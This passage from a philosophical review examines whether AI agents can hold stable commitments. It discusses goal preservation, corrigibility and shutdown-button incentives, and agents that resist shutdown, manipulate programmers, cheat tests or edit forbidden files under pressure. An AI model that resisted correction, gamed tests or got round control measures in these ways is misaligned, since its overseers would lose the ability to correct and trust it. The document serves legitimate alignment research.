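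Her central claim is difficult to refute because she holds that observers can show that a system lacks the halting mechanism but never that it has one. She compares a model that behaves perfectly to a courtroom recording that repeats a witness's words, so even flawless behavior would not count against the claim. But her prediction that every boundary in a trained model gives way under enough pressure is testable. It would be undermined if a model's violations stayed near zero in unfamiliar situations, however much the model stood to gain from them.

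### Commitment as a matter of degree

Sarma thinks a system either can be bound by norms or can't. But in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) thinks commitment comes in degrees and that current language models already have a little of it.

He starts by defining a constraint as any physical fact about a system that makes a goal harder to achieve, such as hunger, a small memory or misleading text in the context. He counts a system as committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its constraints allow when those constraints change, which often requires changing strategy. A chess program that plays well by looking five moves ahead fails this test if it keeps the same method once it can look fifty moves ahead.

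The strength of a commitment depends on where this adaptation breaks down. One vegan will eat meat when she is hungry and nothing else is available, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third not even then. Fleig-Goldstein counts one system as more committed than another if every constraint that defeats its commitment also defeats the other's, but not vice versa. If agent A edits the forbidden file only after compaction has dropped the rule, and agent B edits it both then and near a deadline, A is more committed than B. An agent C that edits the file only when a user pleads with it can't be ranked against either.

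Being trained on rewards doesn't prevent a system from being bound by a rule. A dog trained with rewards to leave food on the table, even when strongly tempted, has a commitment, though probably one too weak for us to hold the dog responsible. GPT-3 would often accept a user's false correction that 3 + 3 is 7, while GPT-4 stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein sees GPT-4's behavior as showing a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized, and drew another elephant. He considers the inability to correct a mistake that someone has pointed out a sign of very weak commitment.

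To test his criterion, a researcher would give the coding agent its job and its rule, then impose constraints one at a time, such as a smaller context, a broken tool, a deadline or a false claim that the other team has agreed to the edit. Each time, she would check whether the agent kept the rule and whether it changed its methods to do so, for instance by copying the rule into its notes before compaction or by asking the other team. She would also relax constraints to see whether the agent used the extra memory or time. The goal would have to include the repair as well as the rule, since an agent could avoid editing the file by doing nothing. The experiment would identify the conditions under which each agent fails.

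A second round could distinguish weakness from a justified exception. Two people might both eat meat on the desert island, one believing it is wrong and the other believing that the rule against it doesn't apply to survival. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that strengthening their resolve would change the first person's behavior but not the second's. Jiang and Tang counted it as a violation when a medical agent overrode a safety lock to save a patient, and this test could help determine whether that was weakness or a justified exception. The result would be harder to interpret for an AI system, because training meant to strengthen its resolve may also change its view of which exceptions are allowed.

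This approach avoids guessing at an agent's real goals, because the researcher chooses the goal and measures how well the agent serves it. But it reveals little about motive. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that someone who recycles only to win people's trust and later deceive them is committed to recycling as a means to that end, but a developer would still want to know about the planned deception.

The limits Fleig-Goldstein measures can be structural, motivational or both, since a poor memory and a lack of resolve both count as constraints. He also holds that observing the right kind of adaptation proves some commitment exists, so no later failure could disprove it. The account would lose much of its value, however, if the conditions that make an agent fail in one set of tasks didn't predict where it would fail in another. *PropensityBench* gives some reason to worry about this, since giving a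 forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name made o4-mini far more likely to use it. Fleig-Goldstein calls such limits alien, and thinks people will have to decide afresh which of them to excuse.

### When two norms conflict

It is sometimes right to break a rule. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of a person who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. She has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to prevent the accident, and she has to weigh them to decide what she ought to do all things considered. Sarma's first requirement could rule out this weighing. A person who never traded a promise against another duty would let the accident happen. Sarma requires only certain boundaries to be absolute, but she doesn't explain what a system should do when two of them conflict.

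*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) argues that language models fail because they can't weigh conflicting norms against each other. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a user who wants dangerous information can describe a situation in which refusing seems unhelpful. In Millière's view, the model then follows whichever disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly.

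People fall for similar tricks. A con artist may pose as a colleague who has lost access to files just before a deadline, so that an employee's duty to help conflicts with her duty to protect information. Time pressure, stress and a heavy workload make the trick more likely to succeed. But the employee can stop and ask whether she could help without handing over a password, and training can make her better at noticing such conflicts. Millière thinks this ability explains why people are usually much harder to fool.

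He calls the training of language models shallow for two reasons. It leaves the unwanted abilities in place and mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. It also teaches models to respond well to the kinds of prompt they were trained on, so developers keep having to fix one attack after another.

Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem in the models Millière tested. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. For Millière, real deliberation means noticing a conflict even in an unfamiliar case, judging how much each norm matters there, resolving the conflict on principle, and acting on the result. R1 is now long out of date, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Newer agents can still fail to act on the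 result, as the gap between what they know and what they do has shown.

Millière describes mainly a structural limit in learned control, because the models lack an ability. He doesn't think the limit is permanent, and he welcomed an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies. The limit is also partly motivational, because which norm a model follows when norms conflict depends partly on how strongly training has reinforced each one.

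Kutasov and colleagues' later experiments fit his diagnosis in one respect, because training worked much better when it explained the ethical reasons. But training on conversations about other people's dilemmas was successful, which suggests that fine-tuning can affect behaviour well beyond the prompts a model has practised on, at least when it teaches reasons. His view that deliberation is the missing element would be hard to defend if a model handled unfamiliar conflicts well without deliberating, or if it deliberated well and gave in just as often.

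### Whether only living things can be agents

Some philosophers think that the trouble starts much earlier, because a language model has nothing at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its own continued existence makes some things good for it and others bad.
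- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with the environment and adjusts them according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually produces the membrane and chemicals it is made of, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it steers accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros don't require metabolism. A person also sustains an identity through her habits, and someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher acquires standards for her work that have little to do with survival.

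They argue that ChatGPT fails three conditions for agency: it isn't produced by its own activity, its goals come from outside, and it acts only when prompted. Memory, tools and repeated turns bring it somewhat closer to meeting the third condition, but not the other two. They therefore call it an automaton, or a "library-that-talks". The limit is both structural and motivational, because the system doesn't maintain itself and so nothing matters to it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) goes further and argues that algorithms will always be tools.

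*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also holds that a system's norms are only borrowed if an engineer chose its reward, and that citing evolution as the source of an organism's rewards only moves the question of where norms come from back a step. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is sympathetic to the living-systems view, allows that reinforcement learning captures part of what is missing, because the system's interaction with its environment includes an evaluation of how well it is doing.

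*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) replies more directly. It starts from similar conditions but argues that whether a system meets them depends on the reference frame an observer chooses. A thermostat can count as an agent in one frame and not in another. If so, there may be no single correct answer to whether a language model is an agent either. Barandiaran and Almendros could respond that the bacterium sets its own boundary regardless of who observes it.

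Self-maintenance also seems to be the wrong test of whether an agent can keep commitments. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but don't govern themselves, because their reactions depend on their species and not on what they have learned as individuals. A bacterium maintains itself but can't make a commitment. People also keep many commitments that others assigned to them, such as an employer's safety rules, sometimes against their own interests, so the origin of a norm doesn't settle whether someone can live by it.

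The living-systems view is mainly about what agency is, so good behaviour by an ordinary language model would not refute it, but its relevance to commitments could be tested. A researcher could give one group of agents a stake in their own survival, for example by making them earn their computing time, and check whether they keep their rules better than agents with no such stake. If living systems keep commitments better because something matters to them, the first group should do better. The shutdown experiments suggest it might do worse, since under the looser instructions every model resisted shutdown more when told it would never run again.

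## What would keep an agent's commitments stable over time

An agent that wants to finish its task has a reason to stay running, and it may have a similar reason to keep its goals as they are. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract this. If he is right, a capable agent would keep its goals stable without special training.

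### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If someone tries to make it care about checkers as well, the robot predicts that it would then play less chess. It judges that future by its current goal, which gives checkers no value, so it resists the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

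The argument requires an agent that chooses actions for their effect on a goal, can predict how changing itself would alter its later behaviour, and has preferences consistent enough to amount to a goal. Omohundro expects powerful systems to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, using time and energy without ending up better off. A system that can rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws.

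Language-model agents meet these conditions only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 gave opposite answers to the same question about being disconnected, and some agents that took over a fund that had drifted from its goal named the right goal but kept the wrong shares. An agent can also have strong reasons to protect a goal but lack the control to do so.

Even a consistent agent would sometimes accept new goals. Omohundro thinks that a system facing destruction might agree to a change that preserves some of its original goals, and that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a company's products. In a conflict, an agent might also make itself value revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, so that others believe its threats. The reasoning resembles the case for resolute choice, since the agent adopts a disposition because it benefits from having it.

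Goal preservation doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its rules, either. An agent that gives too little weight to a rule against editing schema.sql could resist every attempt to change that weight and still edit the file whenever a deadline got close enough.

### Judging the future by today's goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, every action has two parts, an effect on the world and a choice of the goal or the decision rule that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can therefore rewrite itself at any time. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, giving later ones less weight:

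total = s_0 + γ s_1 + γ² s_2 + ...

Here s_k is the score k steps from now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Their example is another chess player, which sends its moves through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. As an invented illustration, suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent now earns 0.6 per move on average, and that it would earn only 0.1 by the original goal once it stopped caring about chess. The three agents would value their options as follows:

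| | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant agent | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic agent | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have at that time. It can get a perfect score forever by replacing its goal, so it types the command to do so. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

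The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but doesn't realise that a new goal would change how it plays. It expects 6 points whether or not its goal is replaced, so it has no reason to replace the goal or to avoid replacing it, and could damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent uses its present goal to judge a change of goal, and it foresees how the change would affect its play. It expects 0.6 from the current move and 0.1 from each later one, for a total value of 1.5, so it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also be best by its original goal. Nobody has to punish it for modifying itself, and it can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

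They admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition. An earlier proof showed only that a safe optimal policy exists, while theirs shows that every optimal policy is safe in this sense. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess player might still leave its goal alone and hack the chess program to report wins that never happened.

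A language-model agent faces a similar choice during compaction, because the summary it writes affects what it will pursue afterwards. An agent that foresaw this effect and cared about the rule would put the warning about schema.sql first, while one that ignored the effect would see no reason to include it. The analogy is loose, since language models don't calculate totals like these, but it suggests an experiment. A researcher could tell the model that whoever continues the job will see only the summary, then check whether more of the constraints survive.

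### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't work out every decision the successor will make, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The reference entry *Tiling agents* describes an agent as tiling itself when it generates further agents of its own kind, and discusses how the original could trust them to keep similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that such trust is surprisingly hard to establish for an agent that acts only on proofs.

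The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal proof system strong enough for basic arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the same claim expressed as a statement inside T. Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system T can prove that a statement P is true provided that T proves it, then T can already prove P. Even a reliable system therefore can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. It can do so only for statements it can already prove.

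The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these it derives P. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that □L implies □P. If T also proves that □P implies P, then it proves that □L implies P, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore also proves □L, and P follows.

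Suppose a coding agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, T permits that step only if T already proves that b is safe.
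4. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

If T had an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, the agent could prove that any action was safe, even a harmful one. Let P be "deleting the customer database is safe". The axiom would give □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove P.

One way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. The agent uses a system that includes everything in T plus the assumption that T is reliable, so it can trust a successor that uses only T. But each generation's system has to be weaker than the one before. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions can approve a chain of ten successors, and the last can't approve another.

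Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, which replaces the fixed number of levels with a symbol, κ, whose value the agent never learns. In the discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one commenter suspected that the chain would still end when some successor found out that κ was too small. Someone replied that no agent in the chain ever discovers anything about κ, so each can always build another. They added that researchers had so far managed this only for modest kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and meliorizers, which look for an improvement on a fallback plan. Researchers had not yet managed it for an agent that seeks the best plan.

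Other solutions restrict the world or the agent. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves when the environment has a specific causal structure and the agents can prove some convenient properties about it. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for further research on tiling, asks whether it would be enough to keep the top level of the learning process permanently fixed and let everything below it improve. The agent would never have to approve a new version of that level, but it also couldn't correct a mistake there.

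The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Current self-improving coding agents rely on testing instead. They edit their own code and keep the versions that do well on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. The score may be an even poorer guide to whether those descendants will keep the same rules, since programming benchmarks mostly check whether the code works.

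The Löbian obstacle is clearly a structural limit, because caring more about the goal wouldn't give the agent a proof. But it applies to agents that insist on proof, and language-model agents don't. The broken rules and drifting goals described so far can all be explained without Löb's theorem.

### When the goal itself is wrong

A realistic agent protects a bad goal as carefully as a good one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers specify the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If learning values from experience changes its original goal, the agent will also want to modify itself to stop learning.

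Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure any system it builds can be corrected too. They studied a simple version of the problem in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent pursues one goal if nobody presses the button and a different goal, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does.

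The outcome depends on how much the agent values being shut down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the button. The agent can manipulate them to change that chance to 10 or 90 percent, but the effort reduces the value of carrying on to 9.

| Value of being shut down | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage them from pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
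|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent leaves the decision about shutdown to its programmers only when it values being shut down and continuing to run about equally. An agent that values shutdown too little will prevent it, and one that values it too much will cause it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, a method from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two equal as circumstances change. It adds a correction f to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button:

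f = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody does)

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this correction shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice anything to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. But it also won't sacrifice anything to stay correctable. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the correction compensates it for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown.

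The agent also behaves as if the button will never be pressed, which leads to strange plans. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about the button might solve this problem. They are less hopeful about the machinery, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

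Later proposals give up on making the AI indifferent to shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) suggests giving the AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it ever escaped human control it would switch itself off rather than do harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than they did, and notes that an AI with access to its own off-button will simply press it. But an agent without that access could still gain by frightening people into pressing the button.

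Another proposal is for the agent to value satisfying its future goals as well as its present ones. It would then have less reason to resist changes to its goals, but like the hedonistic agent, it would have an incentive to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy.

The tension is much milder in an agent that takes its goals from the prompt, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do in the shutdown tests. Training such an agent against drift could bring the tension back.

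### Stable goals and stable procedures

An agent can change its goals and still be stable if it keeps to a fixed procedure for changing them. Suppose a developer instructs an agent never to edit schema.sql unless the other team agrees. The agent refuses to edit the file on Monday, then edits it on Tuesday after the team agrees. It acted on the same commitment both days, even though its behavior changed.

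Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the ideal as a switch that replaces one goal with another. The agent should want the switch to keep working, even if it can rewrite itself, but should have no preference about whether anyone presses it. In the construction example, the correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the switch is pressed but gives it no reason to keep the switch connected to the machines.

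*Sequence 12*, a summary of essays from a project called Axionic Agency, draws a similar line. It says an agent can refine its values but would destroy its agency if it disabled its ability to revise preferences. It adds that a reflective agent can't choose to do this, because choosing requires that ability. This doesn't follow, because an agent that has the ability while it chooses can choose to lose it afterwards, as a patient does when agreeing to a general anaesthetic. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would also have a reason to stop learning new values.

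A fixed procedure for revising an agent's goals can be wrong too. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is unsure what people want and whose goal is to maximise their internal satisfaction. Its programmers expect that if it alarms them, they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead, the agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists when the programmers try to switch it off. It is willing to learn, but only about the question they originally gave it. Making the revision procedure revisable helps only if the agent will also accept changes to how that procedure is revised, so at some point the programmers need a way to intervene that doesn't depend on what the agent considers a good reason.

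### Dispositions, control and limits on action

Developers can try to stabilise a commitment by making the agent more strongly disposed to keep it, by improving its learned control, or by limiting what it can do.

A stronger disposition to follow a rule helps when another goal would otherwise outweigh the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have gained such a disposition from training on ethical reasons. But an agent committed enough to resist a manipulative user may also resist the developer's attempts to change the rule. Training would have to teach the agent who may change the rule as well as how much the rule matters.

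Better learned control helps an agent that remembers a rule but fails to apply it, but it doesn't determine which commitments deserve keeping. An agent with excellent control would reliably carry out a mistaken instruction or follow an outdated list of rules like the one Zhu and Yuan inserted.

A limit on what an agent can do works regardless of what the agent remembers or prefers. *Agency Under Pressure*, an archived summary of another Axionic post, claims that such limits hold under pressure that would break rules about what the agent should do. It concludes that developers must remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, not just discourage them.

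The project's evidence comes from a test of its own design. McFadzean (2026), in *VIII.5 — Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure*, a paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, describes an agent that has to justify every action in a fixed format. A program checks the justification mechanically, and if it fails, the agent can't act. McFadzean applied four kinds of pressure:

- Rewards: the agent could see rewards for approaching a violation or for delaying, but couldn't cite them as reasons. Its choices didn't drift, while those of a control agent did.
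- Authority: neither agent obeyed unauthorised commands in any step where its justification passed the check.
- Bureaucracy: delays, retries and rejections often stopped the agents from acting, but didn't push either of them towards easier choices.
- A strategic adversary: an opponent adapted to the agent's behaviour. Over 280 steps in which the agent had a real choice, the opponent's measured influence stayed below the limit set for the test.

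McFadzean concludes that pressure makes the agent less available but doesn't redirect its choices. According to *Failure Modes of Pressure*, a summary of the companion post, the agent's completed work fell by more than half as pressure increased. The agent missed deadlines and stopped rather than compromise.

Only the test with rewards separates the agent from the control. Neither the commands nor the bureaucracy affected either agent, so those tests provide no evidence about the check. Part of the main result also follows from the design, since a program that blocks unlawful actions will produce a record of lawful ones. The rewards could still have influenced which permitted action the agent chose, so the absence of drift in that choice is informative. McFadzean also discarded early runs that failed his own validity checks. But *Failure Modes of Pressure* leaves open whether the results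 extend from this deterministic simulation to systems that learn.

The tests also give little support to the claim that preferences can't survive pressure, because none of them used an agent trained to care strongly about its rules. Claude Fable 5 is disposed to stop when it receives a verified request, and that boundary held, though against a milder kind of pressure than an adversary might apply.

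Omohundro gives a reason to doubt the other half of the claim, because he expects an intelligent system to treat a barrier as a problem to solve. If it can't change its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden computation. Agents did something similar on a small scale in *ImpossibleBench*, where they still cheated in other ways when the tests were read-only and they couldn't edit them.

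Soares and colleagues therefore consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their advice is sensible for an agent more capable than its designers, which might get around a limit they thought was secure. For a coding agent that shouldn't edit a particular file, a read-only setting is easy to apply and reliable, and there is little reason to leave it out just because better dispositions would be preferable.

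### Stability held from outside

*Alignment After Agency* (2026), also from the Axionic project, accepts that an agent may lose coherence and examines whether the system around it will then fail safely. It contrasts this approach with research that treats the loss of agency as fatal. On the Axionic view, an interruption of agency is acceptable if it is explicit, limited and recoverable, and the surrounding system can withdraw the agent's powers without its consent.

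External constraints make correction much easier. A developer who wants to lift the ban on editing schema.sql changes a file permission and doesn't need to persuade the agent. But it's doubtful that an agent constrained this way has stable agency. A smoker in a prison without cigarettes doesn't smoke, but she isn't keeping a resolution to quit. If she had asked a friend to lock her cigarettes away, the lock would be part of how she keeps her resolution.

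Because an AI agent's scaffold is part of the agent, the location of a lock doesn't settle whether the agent is committed to the restriction it enforces. The agent's behaviour where the lock doesn't apply is better evidence. Suppose schema.sql is read-only and a failing test can't pass without a change to the database. One agent reports that it is stuck and asks another team for help. Another agent runs a command that alters the database directly. Both leave the file intact, but only the first is acting on what the developer wanted.

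A developer could also remove the lock in a test copy of the project and see whether the agent still leaves the file alone. If it does, the commitment is at least partly its own, and the lock is a backup for when the agent slips. If it edits the file at once, the file permissions were keeping its behavior stable. That may be good enough for schema.sql, but it doesn't protect the developer in situations where nobody thought to add a lock.
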